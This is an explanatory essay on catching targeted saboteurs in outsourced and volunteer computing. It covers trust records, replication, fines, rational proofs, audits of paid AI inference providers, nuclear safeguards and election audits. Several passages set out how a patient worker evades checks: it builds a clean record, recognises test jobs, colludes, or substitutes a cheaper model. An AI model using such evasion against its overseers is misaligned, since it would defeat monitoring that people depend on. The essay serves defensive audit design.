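A model in which attackers adapt can still leave out the targeted saboteur. In *Reliable Information Acquisition in the Presence of Malicious Sources*, Staab (2010) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, mixes and alters the most successful candidates, to evolve attack strategies against a supervisor that preferred workers with accurate records. One of the attackers' six basic strategies was to behave honestly for a number of rounds and then cheat. When 10% of the workers were attackers, the supervisor generally did as well as with none, apparently because attackers had to return mostly correct work to get any jobs.

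But Staab's attackers scored points for accepted work and for the computing they saved, so the algorithm selected for better lazy cheaters. A targeted saboteur is willing to return mostly correct work. If the supervisor gives more jobs to accurate workers, the saboteur also becomes more likely to receive the job it wants to sabotage.

### Getting round a ban

A volunteer project cannot fine anyone, and a ban works only if the supervisor can recognise the worker when it comes back. Sarmenta points out that anyone can open a new email account within minutes and that many home internet connections change their address each time the user dials in. Demanding proof of identity would keep out saboteurs, but probably many well-meaning volunteers too. David Anderson of SETI@home told The New York Times that it was fairly easy to cancel cheaters' accounts, although the cheaters could get others.

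If saboteurs can rejoin at once under new names, Sarmenta's bound becomes roughly f/(q × l), where l is the number of jobs a saboteur does under each name. In the earlier example, saboteurs that stay for 50 jobs can push the error rate to about 1% instead of 0.4%. If they leave after ten jobs, the bound is 5%, which is no better than having no checks. Sarmenta suggests making it slower to rejoin. The supervisor could also keep sending jobs to a worker it has caught and ignore the answers, so the worker doesn't know it needs a new name.

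Bans also affect honest volunteers, whose machines sometimes make mistakes. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) summarises how often Kondo and colleagues found input and output errors on volunteers' machines. About 0.2% of results were wrong, but 35% of the machines had returned at least one wrong result. Banning all of those machines could have reduced a project's computing power by up to 40%.

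A targeted saboteur loses less from a ban than a credit-seeker or an honest volunteer does, because the saboteur no longer needs the account once the supervisor has accepted and used the false answer.

### Trust earned from past checks

Sarmenta's main proposal was to base the amount of further checking on each worker's record. The supervisor estimates each answer's credibility, Sarmenta's term for the probability that it is right, and accepts the answer only when its credibility reaches a chosen threshold. An answer gains credibility when its worker passes more checks or when other workers return the same answer. If every accepted answer has at least a 99.9% chance of being right, on average no more than 0.1% of accepted answers will be wrong.

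For a project that can't enforce bans, Sarmenta sets the credibility of a worker that has passed k checks at 1 − f/k, where f is the assumed fraction of saboteurs. In his example, f is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.999. A newcomer starts with a credibility of 0.8. After six passed checks this rises to 0.967, and the supervisor still has another worker repeat the worker's tasks. After 200 it reaches 0.999, and the supervisor accepts the worker's answers without repeating the tasks.

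In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta tested the scheme on simulated projects. Each had 200 workers and ten batches of 10,000 jobs, so a worker's share was 50 jobs per batch. He ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings. The saboteurs erred at random, as in the model. When he included bans, a banned worker returned in the next batch with a clean record.

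The table shows how many times longer the work takes than with no protection, when 20% of the workers are saboteurs and the supervisor wants at most one wrong result in a million. The two voting figures are calculations, and the others come from the simulations.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Voting: wait for a fixed number of matching answers | more than 32 |
| Voting: wait until one answer leads by a fixed margin | about 16 |
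| Credibility with checks, no bans | about 3.5 |
| Credibility with checks and bans | about 3 |
| Credibility with votes also serving as checks, no bans | just over 2.5 |

Voting alone does badly here because Sarmenta assumes, pessimistically, that the saboteurs' wrong answers match. When a fifth of the workers are dishonest, more than 1% of the results are wrong even if each job requires six matching answers. Credibility lets the supervisor give more weight to proven workers, so fewer of them need to agree. With this method, the average error rate in these simulations never exceeded the chosen limit, whatever the sabotage rate.

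The formula 1 − f/k depends on a guess about how often saboteurs err. A saboteur that errs on a share 1/k of its jobs will pass about k checks before it fails one, so Sarmenta assumes that a saboteur with k passes errs at about that rate. This is reasonable if the saboteur errs at random. But a saboteur that is waiting for one particular job can pass 200 checks as easily as an honest worker can, and the supervisor will then accept its false answer without giving the job to another worker.

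Sarmenta recognised that saboteurs might earn trust before cheating, which Silaghi and colleagues list as a weakness of credibility systems. Sarmenta also saw that a saboteur might cheat more towards the end of a batch, when it has little left to lose. His suggestions include checking more often near the end, trusting later results less and limiting how many passed checks can count. The limit seems the most useful against a targeted saboteur, which may cheat at any time. If no more than 50 passes counted in the example above, credibility would never exceed 0.996, and every answer would need a second worker.

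A hint of the problem appears even in Sarmenta's simulations with random errors. When he left out bans, the error rate at first fell as saboteurs stayed longer under one name, then jumped when they stayed for more than about 120 jobs. The jump appeared only in later batches, and Sarmenta suspected that surviving saboteurs were carrying their credibility over from one batch to the next. Even with the jump, the error rate stayed below the limit.

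Credibility is also misleading if workers can recognise the test jobs. Sarmenta notes that in a key search the supervisor may know only a few jobs where the right answer is "found", and a clever saboteur can spot them when the same job is sent out again. Suppose a saboteur recognises nine tests out of ten and does those honestly. This cuts its effective check rate from 10% to 1%, and the bound in the first example rises from 0.4% to 3.9%, not far below the 5% expected with no checks.

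Later researchers extended the credibility method to cover workers who sometimes detect the tests, and devised a version that needs no separate test jobs. In simulations, that version reached the same level of correctness in less time than the original. This work deals with a saboteur that cheats whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, but a targeted saboteur only needs to recognise its target, not the tests.

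### Sending the same job to several workers

Duplicating every job works much better than spot-checking against a lone saboteur with one target. If two unrelated workers do each job, the saboteur's false answer differs from the other worker's correct one. The supervisor then gives the job to a third worker, and the saboteur is outvoted. A long record of honest work doesn't help the saboteur, because the supervisor compares only the answers. But duplication at least doubles the computing the project needs.

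Duplication can still fail when workers collude. If a share g of the workers collude and the supervisor assigns m copies of a job at random, the probability that all the copies go to colluders is about g^m. They can then return the same wrong answer, and the supervisor sees complete agreement. If 5% of the workers collude, they receive every copy of about one job in 400 when each job has two copies, and about one in 8,000 when it has three.

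When a job goes to three workers and the majority answer wins, colluders need only two of the copies, and they hold at least two about 0.7% of the time. Silaghi and colleagues describe colluders who cheat only when they are sure of a majority, so all their attempts succeed, and they cause fewer disputed votes than saboteurs who err at random. But they can still leave a clue when an honest worker who did the same job votes against them.

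To use these clues, Silaghi and colleagues collect three answers to every job and postpone the decision. They first identify the workers whose errors look independent, then look for groups that have won disputed votes against apparently honest workers. Staab instead measures how often each pair of workers votes the same way. Honest workers almost always agree with each other, so they form the largest cluster if they are in the majority.

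Colluders can avoid both kinds of detection by cheating only on jobs where they hold every copy, since no honest worker's result can then contradict theirs. Staab acknowledges that his algorithm can't detect this attack, but it gives colluders fewer chances to cheat. Even if they control half the workers, they will hold every copy of only 3% of jobs when each job has five copies, and 0.8% when each has seven. They also have to know how many copies exist, so Staab suggests varying the number.

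Duplication gives less protection when more jobs would serve the colluders' purpose. If they need one particular job and the supervisor sends out two copies, they have one chance in 400 of receiving both. If any job will do, they can wait until they receive both copies of one. This will happen for about 25 jobs in a batch of 10,000, and they can falsify those without any risk from duplication. Duplication therefore hardly hinders this second attack, even though the smallest harmful number may be 1 in both cases.

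One person can also increase g, the colluding share, by registering many accounts (a Sybil attack) or using a virus to take over other people's computers. If g rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that the colluders hold both copies of a job rises from one in 400 to one in 25.

Einstein@Home, a volunteer project that searches for pulsars, accepts a result only if machines belonging to at least two different volunteers agree on it, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). This stops volunteers from confirming their own results with a second machine on the same account, but not with a second account under another name. The project required three matching results in its first year and two after that. Domingues and colleagues link the reduction to a more demanding stage of the search and see it as evidence of how much computing power replication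 uses.

### What volunteer projects have seen and done

The documented cheating at SETI@home was mostly for credit and a place in the user ranking, according to The New York Times. Armin Lenz, a former executive at a commercial distributed computing company, told the newspaper that any incentive would invite cheating, "be it stats, money or giveaways". Domingues and colleagues write that SETI@home introduced large-scale duplication to deal with faulty hardware and users who claimed credit for work they hadn't done.

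Duplicating work is a good way to catch users who cheat to climb a ranking, because they need to fake a lot of work. Faking an alien signal would also have been difficult, because scientists personally studied any positive result that passed the automatic tests, as Sarmenta notes. Hiding a real signal would have been easier, because nobody has a reason to check an ordinary negative result.

Most volunteer projects now run on BOINC, software that a team led by David Anderson began to develop in 2002. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) reports about 30 projects and 700,000 active devices. In its basic form, BOINC sends every job to two unrelated computers, and to a third if their results disagree. Projects can use a refinement called adaptive replication to avoid halving their computing power.

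For each computer and program version, the server counts how many jobs in a row a second computer has confirmed. Above a certain count, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and the chance of duplication falls towards zero as the count grows. According to BOINC's documentation page *Job replication*, the server decides at random whether to duplicate a job.

The server can therefore accept nearly all answers from a computer with a long good record without comparing them with another computer's. If the chance of duplication has fallen to 1%, a single false answer has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The same answer would have had little chance of being accepted when the computer was new, because the server then duplicated all its work.

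Anderson writes that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. This is plausible for volunteers who err regularly, because they can't build up a long run of confirmed results. But adaptive replication can't be relied on to protect a project that depends on one particular answer, because a patient saboteur can earn the same exemption from replication as an honest volunteer.

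A volunteer may be able to see how much trust a computer has earned. In a forum thread at MilkyWay@home (2023), one volunteer posted the project's figures for their machine, which included 23 consecutive valid tasks. Another replied that adaptive replication appeared to be in use. A saboteur could watch the same count and wait for it to grow. BOINC's code is public, so anyone can study how the server uses the count.

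The shortage of known cases of targeted corruption is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. If a trusted computer returned one false answer and the server sent out no second copy of the job, the project would have nothing to compare the answer with. Even if a second copy exposed the false answer, the error would probably look like a hardware fault. At the error rate Kondo and colleagues measured, a batch of 10,000 jobs contains about 22 innocent errors. Cheating for credit is much easier to notice because it takes many false results and puts the cheater high in a public ranking.

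A better reason to think that targeted sabotage has been rare in these projects is that few people have anything to gain from one false result in a search for pulsars or aliens. This reason doesn't apply to a job where one wrong answer is worth a lot to the worker.

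## Setting pay and fines when the worker has something else to gain

A volunteer project can do little to punish a cheater except close its account. A supervisor that pays its workers can also withhold pay and impose fines, which can make cheating unprofitable on average even if the supervisor checks few outputs. Belenkiy and colleagues calculated how large the fine must be for a worker that cares only about pay and saving computation. That fine is far too small for a worker that gains something else from a wrong output.

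### The fine that deters a lazy cheater

Suppose a worker earns r for each output. If the supervisor catches a wrong one, the worker loses the pay for it and owes a fine F. Let p be the probability that the supervisor catches a given wrong output. If the supervisor checks at random and recognises every error, p is the check rate.

A worker that makes up an answer at no cost keeps the pay with probability 1 − p and owes the fine with probability p. Its expected return is

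(1 − p)r − pF,

which is zero or less if

F/r ≥ (1 − p)/p.

With p = 3%, the fine has to be about 32 times the pay. Honest work still earns a profit, because otherwise nobody would take the job. A worker that wants money therefore does the work.

A smaller fine would often be enough. Compared with an honest worker, the cheater gains only the computing cost it saves, c, and loses r + F with probability p. Honesty therefore pays at least as well if F ≥ c/p − r. If computing an output costs 60% of the pay, a fine of 19 times the pay is enough. The supervisor usually doesn't know c but does know that it is less than r, so Belenkiy and colleagues can set a fine that works for every lazy cheater.

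The fine must be much larger if a worker can guess the right answer most of the time. If "no alien signal" is right 99% of the time, a 3% check rate catches a worker that always answers "no" on only 0.03% of its jobs, and the fine must be more than 3,300 times the pay. To prevent this, Belenkiy and colleagues have the worker also return a hash of all its intermediate results, which it can't produce without running the calculation. A correct guess then fails the check because the hash is wrong, so the chance of catching the worker goes back up to about 3%. The hash doesn't stop a saboteur, which runs the whole calculation anyway.

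### One wrong output worth a thousand jobs

Now suppose the worker does all the work, corrupts one output and receives an outside gain V if nobody notices. An honest worker earns r − c. The saboteur expects

(1 − p)(r + V) − pF − c.

The computing cost is the same in both cases and cancels out. Sabotage is no more profitable than honesty if

F ≥ (1 − p)V/p − r.

If V is 1,000 times the pay and p is 3%, the fine has to be more than 32,000 times the pay. The table gives both fines as multiples of the pay.

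| Chance of catching the error (p) | Fine that deters any lazy cheater | Fine that deters an outside gain of 1,000 times the pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98,999 |
| 3% | 32 | 32,332 |
| 10% | 9 | 8,999 |
| 50% | 1 | 999 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 52 |

A worker that corrupts one output loses p(r + F) on average. If the supervisor sets the fine F at r(1 − p)/p, this average loss equals r, the pay for one job. It is the same at any check rate, because a supervisor that checks less often has to set a larger fine to compensate. The loss is enough to deter a worker that only wants to save computing, since the saving is always less than r. But an outside gain can be any size, and at a 3% check rate, sabotage is profitable if the gain is more than 1.03 times the pay.

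The formula assumes that the worker loses V if caught. A worker that has stolen a key and already used it keeps the gain even if caught, so the condition becomes F ≥ V/p − r. If the supervisor catches 3% of errors, this raises the minimum fine only slightly, from 32,332 to 33,332 times the pay. If it catches every error, the minimum fine rises from zero to 999 times the pay.

### Fines that workers can't pay or don't mind paying

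In the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, a worker gets a job only if it has enough credit to cover the fine, so large fines shut out honest workers without savings. In their evaluation, Belenkiy and colleagues treat fines of up to 25 times the pay as practical. When p is 3%, deterring even a lazy cheater takes a larger fine than that. To keep the fine within this limit, the supervisor would have to raise p to one in 26.

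For a worker with an outside gain, the same cap on fines leads to almost complete checking. Solving the condition for p gives

p ≥ V/(V + r + F).

If the worker's outside gain V is 1,000 times the pay and the fine F is 25 times the pay, the check rate p must be at least 97.5% to deter them. Some workers can't be fined, which is called limited liability. If they can lose only their pay for the job, a 3% check rate deters them only when their outside gain is at most about 3% of that pay.

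Raising p is usually the better option, because a fine of 52 times the pay is enough when p is 95%. If 95% of workers are honest, a supervisor might reach that level by giving every job to a second worker.

The fine also has to take away something the worker cares about. A worker using a stolen account, for example, loses somebody else's deposit. In the formula, V is the amount of money that would persuade the worker to give up the corruption. A business rival probably has such an amount. Someone who wants a project to fail out of conviction may not, and a government agency's amount may be larger than any fine a supervisor could collect.

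The supervisor has to estimate V without seeing it. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on blockchains, describes a test that compares the lowest possible cost of an attack with the highest possible profit. The profit includes gains made elsewhere, such as bets on the price swings that the attack causes. This is the right comparison for a saboteur, but it is much harder to put an upper limit on the profit from all such bets than on the computing a lazy worker saves.

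Much of the research on incentives assumes that workers have no outside gains. Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, assume that participants want financial gain. Khouzani, Pham and Cid, in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion*, assume that contractors are lazy. They consider cryptographic proofs, which take far more computing, justified where someone suspects that contractors are malicious.

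Under this assumption, *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* concludes that a supervisor in one volunteer computing scenario can always get the correct answer while checking with an arbitrarily small probability. This can't hold when the worker has an outside gain and faces a limited fine, because the checking probability needed to deter cheating, V/(V + r + F), is then a fixed number above zero.

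### How many errors a malicious worker can afford

Belenkiy and colleagues discuss malicious contractors, who may "pursue a utility function outside our model". They try to limit the damage by giving no more jobs to a worker without enough credit. They don't try to deter these contractors with a fine matched to V.

Suppose a malicious worker gets a share y of its outputs wrong. It earns r per job and loses p(r + F) on average for each wrong output, so its credit doesn't shrink over time as long as

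r − y × p(r + F) ≥ 0.

Belenkiy and colleagues define a deterrent factor d = pF/r, which is the average fine for a wrong output as a multiple of the pay. The condition then becomes

y ≤ 1/(p + d).

At the basic fine, which is just enough to deter lazy cheaters, d is 1 − p and the limit is y ≤ 1, so the worker can get every output wrong and still break even. If the supervisor raises d to 5 while p stays at 3%, the fine is 167 times the pay, and the worker can get only about 20% of its outputs wrong before it loses money. If 5% of workers are malicious, just under 1% of accepted results will then be wrong.

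This limit may be good enough for a job that tolerates scattered errors, but it applies only to the number of errors, and the worker still chooses which outputs to corrupt. It allows a worker with 1,000 jobs about 199 wrong outputs, while a targeted saboteur may need only one. The saboteur can do the other 999 jobs honestly and finish with plenty of credit, even if the supervisor catches the one error and collects the fine.

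To reduce the allowance to one error in 1,000 jobs, the supervisor would have to set the fine at about 33,000 times the pay, and the worker could still afford the one error it wanted. That fine is nearly the same as the one for an outside gain of 1,000 times the pay, because in both cases one error has to cost the worker about as much as it earns from 1,000 jobs.

Küpçü, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the problem in *Incentivized outsourced computation resistant to malicious contractors* (2017). He lists hiding the job and its inputs from the contractor as one protection the job's owner may want. This could make it harder for a saboteur to find the output it wants to corrupt, which a larger fine would not do.

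### Paying more for the truth

Fines work only if the supervisor sometimes finds the error. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, showed that for some problems the supervisor never has to verify the answer. The supervisor instead calculates the pay from the worker's answer and a small random test, using a rule under which the true answer earns the most on average.

One of their examples is a logical formula with n yes/no variables. The supervisor wants to know how many of the 2^n possible settings make the formula true. Counting them can take an enormous amount of work, but testing one setting is easy. Let z be the share of settings that the worker reports as making the formula true, and let a = z² + (1 − z)². The supervisor tests one random setting and pays

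- 2z − a + 1 if the formula is true for that setting,
- 2(1 − z) − a + 1 if it is false.

This is a version of Brier's rule, which forecasters use to score predictions. If the true share is t, a worker that reports z earns 2(z − t)² less on average than one that reports t, so telling the truth is always the most profitable choice.

A formula with 20 variables has about a million possible settings, and the supervisor tests only one of them, chosen at random. If exactly half the settings make the formula true and payments are in dollars, a worker that reports 50% receives $1.50. A worker that reports 60% receives either $1.68 or $1.28, each with probability 1/2. That averages $1.48, so the lie costs the worker two cents on average.

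All this assumes the worker wants only the payment. If a false answer also brings the worker an outside gain V, the truth remains the best answer only if V is no larger than the expected reward lost by giving the false one. Here, two cents is enough to make an error of ten percentage points worthwhile. The supervisor never finds out that the answer is wrong, so the worker doesn't risk losing V.

Small lies cost the worker even less, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A worker that misstates the count by one setting loses about two trillionths of a dollar. Azar and Micali use the same payment rule to decide whether at least half of the settings make a formula true. If exactly half do, undercounting by one changes the answer from yes to no.

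In research on rational proofs, the utility gap is the payment that a worker loses by giving a wrong answer. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) explains that the size of this gap matters even without sabotage, because a lazy worker may not bother to find the right answer unless it pays better by some minimum amount. An outside gain raises that minimum to V or more.

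The supervisor can widen the gap by multiplying all the payments by the same number, but honest workers then receive larger payments too. To make the ten-point lie cost $1,000, the supervisor has to multiply the payments by 50,000, so a worker that truthfully reports 50% receives $75,000. Making the one-setting lie cost as much requires a maximum payment of about $1.1 quadrillion. A fine is cheaper for the supervisor in this respect, because an honest worker never pays it if the checks make no mistakes.

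### Paid AI inference

Companies and individuals with suitable computers now charge by the request for inference, which means producing answers with an AI model. The customer sees the answer but not the model that produced it, so a provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model than the one it advertises, perhaps for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a test for such substitution, describes a low rate of substitution as both hard to detect and economically relevant, because it saves money while leaving most answers untouched.

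In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) designed a market in which strangers sell inference on their own machines. The market holds each payment for seven days. After a worker delivers an answer, a public random number determines whether an auditor reruns the request. If the auditor confirms that the worker cheated, the worker loses all the payments the market still holds.

The deposit therefore consists of the worker's own recent earnings. A worker that answers 2,000 requests a day has 14,000 payments at stake. Lin and Zhang assume that an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, and calculate that the market needs to check only one answer in about 12,600. They double that rate for safety, which means one audit every three days for this worker. These are example figures from a model of the market, not measurements of how often workers cheat.

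At the lower check rate, each wrong answer costs the worker one payment on average, and doubling the rate raises this to two. That is enough to deter the lazy cheater the scheme was built for, which saves less than one payment per answer by running a cheaper model. But a worker that uses the right model for every request and alters one chosen answer has about a 99.99% chance of going undetected, even at the doubled rate. It can expect to profit if the altered answer brings it an outside gain of more than about two payments.

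A worker's pay and deposit can both be tiny. Lin and Zhang cite the published prices of BeeNet, a running network that holds earnings for seven days as a deposit. Its contributors earn $0.056 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. A worker that answers 2,000 requests a day with 1,000 tokens each would earn about 11 cents a day and have 78 cents at stake. If somebody paid it a dollar to alter one answer, it would still profit even if it were caught and lost the whole deposit.

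The market could hold payments for longer, but honest workers whom an audit wrongly flags would then lose a larger deposit. In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, audits wrongly flag one honest answer in 1,000, and honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income to these mistakes. The market can then deter gains of up to nine payments per answer, however long it holds the money. To deter a gain of 1,000 payments, it would need an audit that wrongly flags at most nine honest answers in a million.

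Lin and Zhang acknowledge that their calculation counts only saved computing and that a worker might profit in other ways, for example by reselling customers' prompts. They propose sending outside workers only requests that customers have agreed to let them read. This reduces the harm from leaked prompts, but it doesn't stop a worker from altering the answer to a request that looks harmless.

Other markets require providers to put up a deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) gives typical figures for such systems. Deposits range from 1,000 to 10,000 times the pay per request, and the systems re-run 0.5% to 1% of requests and take 10% to 25% of the deposit when they detect cheating. An altered answer therefore costs the provider between 0.5 and 25 times the pay per request on average.

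Shang and colleagues worry about a provider that cheats repeatedly. Each penalty takes a fraction of the remaining deposit, so later penalties are smaller, while the saving from using a cheaper model stays the same. They propose auditing suspicious-looking providers more often. Their guarantee covers providers that cheat at or above a chosen rate, which is 10% in their sample settings. It doesn't cover a provider that alters one answer in a year, because that is far below the chosen rate.

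Checking only part of each calculation makes the necessary penalty even larger. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) have the provider commit to a record of the calculation and then prove that randomly chosen stages are correct. In their test on a large model, a single false stage among the 161 that could be chosen had a 1.9% chance of being checked. If the supervisor audits one request in ten, the penalty must exceed 537 times the gain from cheating. Lim and Yong present this figure as an illustration, not a recommended deposit, and note that faking one stage saves little computing. If the false stage brought an outside gain of 1,000 payments, the penalty would have to exceed 537,000 payments.

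*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) allows for outside gains by comparing the provider's deposit with the "maximum benefit from dishonesty", whatever its source. The paper concludes that cheating loses money at any reasonable probability of a challenge, but whether it does depends on the size of the benefit. If the probability is 3%, the deposit has to be more than 32 times the benefit for cheating to lose money. The system's intended uses include trading programs and judges that settle bets, where one false answer could be worth a great deal.

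In EigenAI, anyone can ask for a re-run during a fixed period after the answer appears. A person who has just lost a bet has a good reason to ask, so a false ruling may be much more likely to be caught than an average error. A laboratory that receives a false score for one molecule among millions has no such reason.

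## Sizing and aiming checks by the harm an error can do

A fine deters sabotage only if the supervisor can guess what the worker stands to gain, which is hard to know. It is often easier to work out how many outputs a saboteur would have to corrupt to do any harm. A supervisor who knows this number can choose a sample size that works whatever the worker's motive. If some outputs matter much more than others, the supervisor can also aim the checks at those.

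### Starting from the smallest harmful number

A random sample of n outputs out of N misses all k* corrupted ones with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k*. Let β be the largest chance of a miss that the supervisor will accept. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/k*)).

For a job of 10,000 outputs and a β of 5%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Smallest harmful number (k*) | Checks needed | Share of the job |
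|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 10 | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 100 | about 295 | 3% |
| 1,000 | about 30 | 0.3% |

Once k* is above about 20, the number of checks needed is close to 3N/k*, so a saboteur who needs ten times as many corruptions can be caught with about a tenth as many checks.

Someone who instead assumes that cheaters get 10% of their outputs wrong will settle on 30 checks, which have only a 3% chance of catching a saboteur who needs to corrupt ten outputs.

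Random sampling can still work against a clever adversary if the adversary must corrupt many items to succeed. Nuclear inspectors and election auditors depend on this.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country declares what it holds, and inspectors measure a sample of the containers. Planning starts from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough for a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

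In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) assumes for planning purposes that any false record is deliberate. It reasons that a diverter, someone who removes material and falsifies the records, will want to falsify the records of as few containers as possible and so will empty each one completely. If the diverter wants a quantity M and each container holds x, the smallest harmful number of falsified records is M/x. Substituting this into the formula above gives the manual's rule, n = N(1 − β^(x/M)).

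In one of the manual's examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium in each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. The diverter has to empty 75 containers, and 470 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In another, a store has 360 containers with 375 grams of plutonium in each. A diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty about 21 of them, and the inspectors need 48 checks for the same chance. The inspectors check a larger share of the containers at the store (13%, compared with 4% at the fuel plant) because the diverter has to empty fewer containers there.

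A diverter might take a little from each of several stores to be less conspicuous. Inspectors allow for this by setting each store's sample size as if all of M were missing from that store. Someone who takes 40% of M from one store and 60% from another then escapes detection in both with probability β^0.4 × β^0.6, which equals β. The manual works through three ways of spreading the 1,500 kg over up to five groups of containers, and the diverter's chance of escaping is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three.

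The diverter could also take a little from each of many containers. Inspectors have quick, crude tests, such as tipping a container to see whether it weighs roughly what it should, and slower, accurate ones. Suppose the crude tests miss any shortfall of up to 20%. A diverter can then take 4 kg from each container at the fuel plant and pass every crude test, but has to tamper with 375 containers instead of 75. With so many false records, 96 accurate measurements are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

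This partly solves the problem of a saboteur who picks errors that the check tends to miss. Here the errors that slip past the crude test are small, so the diverter needs more of them, and a modest number of accurate checks will find one. But this works only because the harm depends on the total weight removed, and a saboteur who needs just one wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't have to keep the error small.

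The formula itself is a good approximation. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that in all cases relevant to safeguards, the formula requires at most three more samples than the exact calculation.

Inspectors often accept more than a 5% chance of a miss. The IAEA lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common target probabilities of detection. At the fuel plant, these would take 36, 111 and 363 checks. The agency adds that the actual probability may be lower than the target, because inspectors can measure a bad container and not recognise it as bad.

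A sample of declared containers also can't reveal material that a country never declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in some countries, the IAEA strengthened its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. A worker can exploit the same gap by computing every score honestly but leaving the best molecule off the final list.

### Election audits

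In an election, the reported margin determines the smallest harmful number of errors. Suppose voters cast 10,000 ballots, and the counting machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, a margin of 500. Misreading a vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner changes the margin by two, so if the reported winner didn't win, the machines must have misread at least 250 ballots. With a β of 10%, the formula gives 92 checks.

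*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes audits that work on this principle. Auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. This limit holds whether a software bug, a broken scanner or fraud caused the wrong outcome, because the calculation depends on how many ballots the machines misread and not on why.

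In a comparison audit, the auditors compare each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of it. With a risk limit of 10%, they can stop after 4.8/m ballots if they have found no discrepancies, where m is the margin as a share of all ballots cast. In the example, m is 5%, so they need 96 ballots. The simple formula gives 92 because it counts a single error as a detection, while the audit allows for finding an error and continuing.

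| Margin, with 10,000 ballots cast | Fewest misread ballots (k*) | Ballots to check if all match |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 24 |
| 5% | 250 | 96 |
| 1% | 50 | 480 |
| 0.2% | 10 | 2,400 |

If the margin is two votes, one misread ballot can change the outcome. The rule then requires 24,000 draws from 10,000 ballots, so the auditors may as well count every ballot.

Discrepancies make the sample larger. With a 5% margin, the sample grows by 140 ballots for each vote for the loser that the machine counted for the winner, and by 28 for each vote for the loser that it failed to read. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that the size of the first sample doesn't matter for controlling the risk, as long as the auditors keep expanding it until the evidence is strong enough. Audit laws had mostly specified only the first sample. California, for example,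 requires a hand count in 1% of precincts, or voting districts. If somebody falsified the count in ten precincts out of 1,000, a 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

An audit designed this way can confirm a result that contains some errors. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials auditing 20 contests counted more than a million ballots by hand and found a 99.98% match with the reported results. The other 0.02% could change the outcome only in an extremely close contest.

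Many voting systems don't report how they read each ballot. Auditors can still run a comparison audit by having a second, unofficial system read every ballot. Without that second reading, they can check only whether the sampled votes favour the reported winner, which takes far more ballots. For a candidate with 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect this kind of audit to examine about 3,860 ballots. A comparison audit needs 120 if there are only two candidates and every vote is valid. A supervisor in outsourced computing usually receives every individual output and so can use the comparison method.

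The risk limit depends on an unaltered paper record and an unpredictable sample. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater". In Merced County, California, in 2011, the auditors posted a second system's reading of all 7,120 ballots online before drawing the sample. Four people then supplied two digits each for the number that determined which ballots to check. The auditors checked 198 ballots, and all matched.

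### Spending more checks on outputs that matter more

These calculations treat all the items in a group as equally useful to an attacker. But precincts vary in size, and someone who falsifies the largest ones needs fewer of them to change the outcome. Aslam, Popa and Rivest warn in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* that methods designed for equal precincts can lose statistical confidence when the sizes differ. In a solo paper with the same title, Rivest (2008) makes each precinct's probability of being audited depend on its size.

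A supervisor can do the same with outputs that differ in value. Suppose that corrupting output i does harm v_i, that the supervisor checks it with probability q_i, and that a check always prevents the harm. A saboteur who corrupts output i can then expect to do harm of

v_i × (1 − q_i).

The supervisor can make a fixed number of checks and wants to make the saboteur's best option as poor as possible. It is safest to assume that the saboteur knows each output's probability of being checked, but not which outputs the supervisor will check. *Audit Games* (2013) models the contest this way, with an auditor who commits to a random plan and an adversary who then attacks the target that suits it best.

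Let t be the most harm the saboteur can expect to do with one corruption. To keep output i at or below t, the supervisor needs v_i(1 − q_i) ≤ t, which means q_i ≥ 1 − t/v_i. If v_i is already no larger than t, the output needs no checks at all. The cheapest plan that achieves t is therefore

q_i = max(0, 1 − t/v_i).

The expected number of checks is the sum of the q_i. It rises as t falls, so the supervisor lowers t until the sum equals the budget. No other plan can do better, since a smaller t would require more checks than the budget allows.

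For example, suppose errors in three outputs would do harm of 10, 5 and 2, and the supervisor can check only one output. Solving (1 − t/10) + (1 − t/5) = 1 gives t ≈ 3.33, so the supervisor checks the first output with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3 and the third never. The saboteur can then expect to do harm of 3.33 by corrupting either of the first two, or 2 by corrupting the third. If the supervisor instead chose among the three outputs with equal probability, the saboteur could expect to do harm of 6.67 by corrupting the first.

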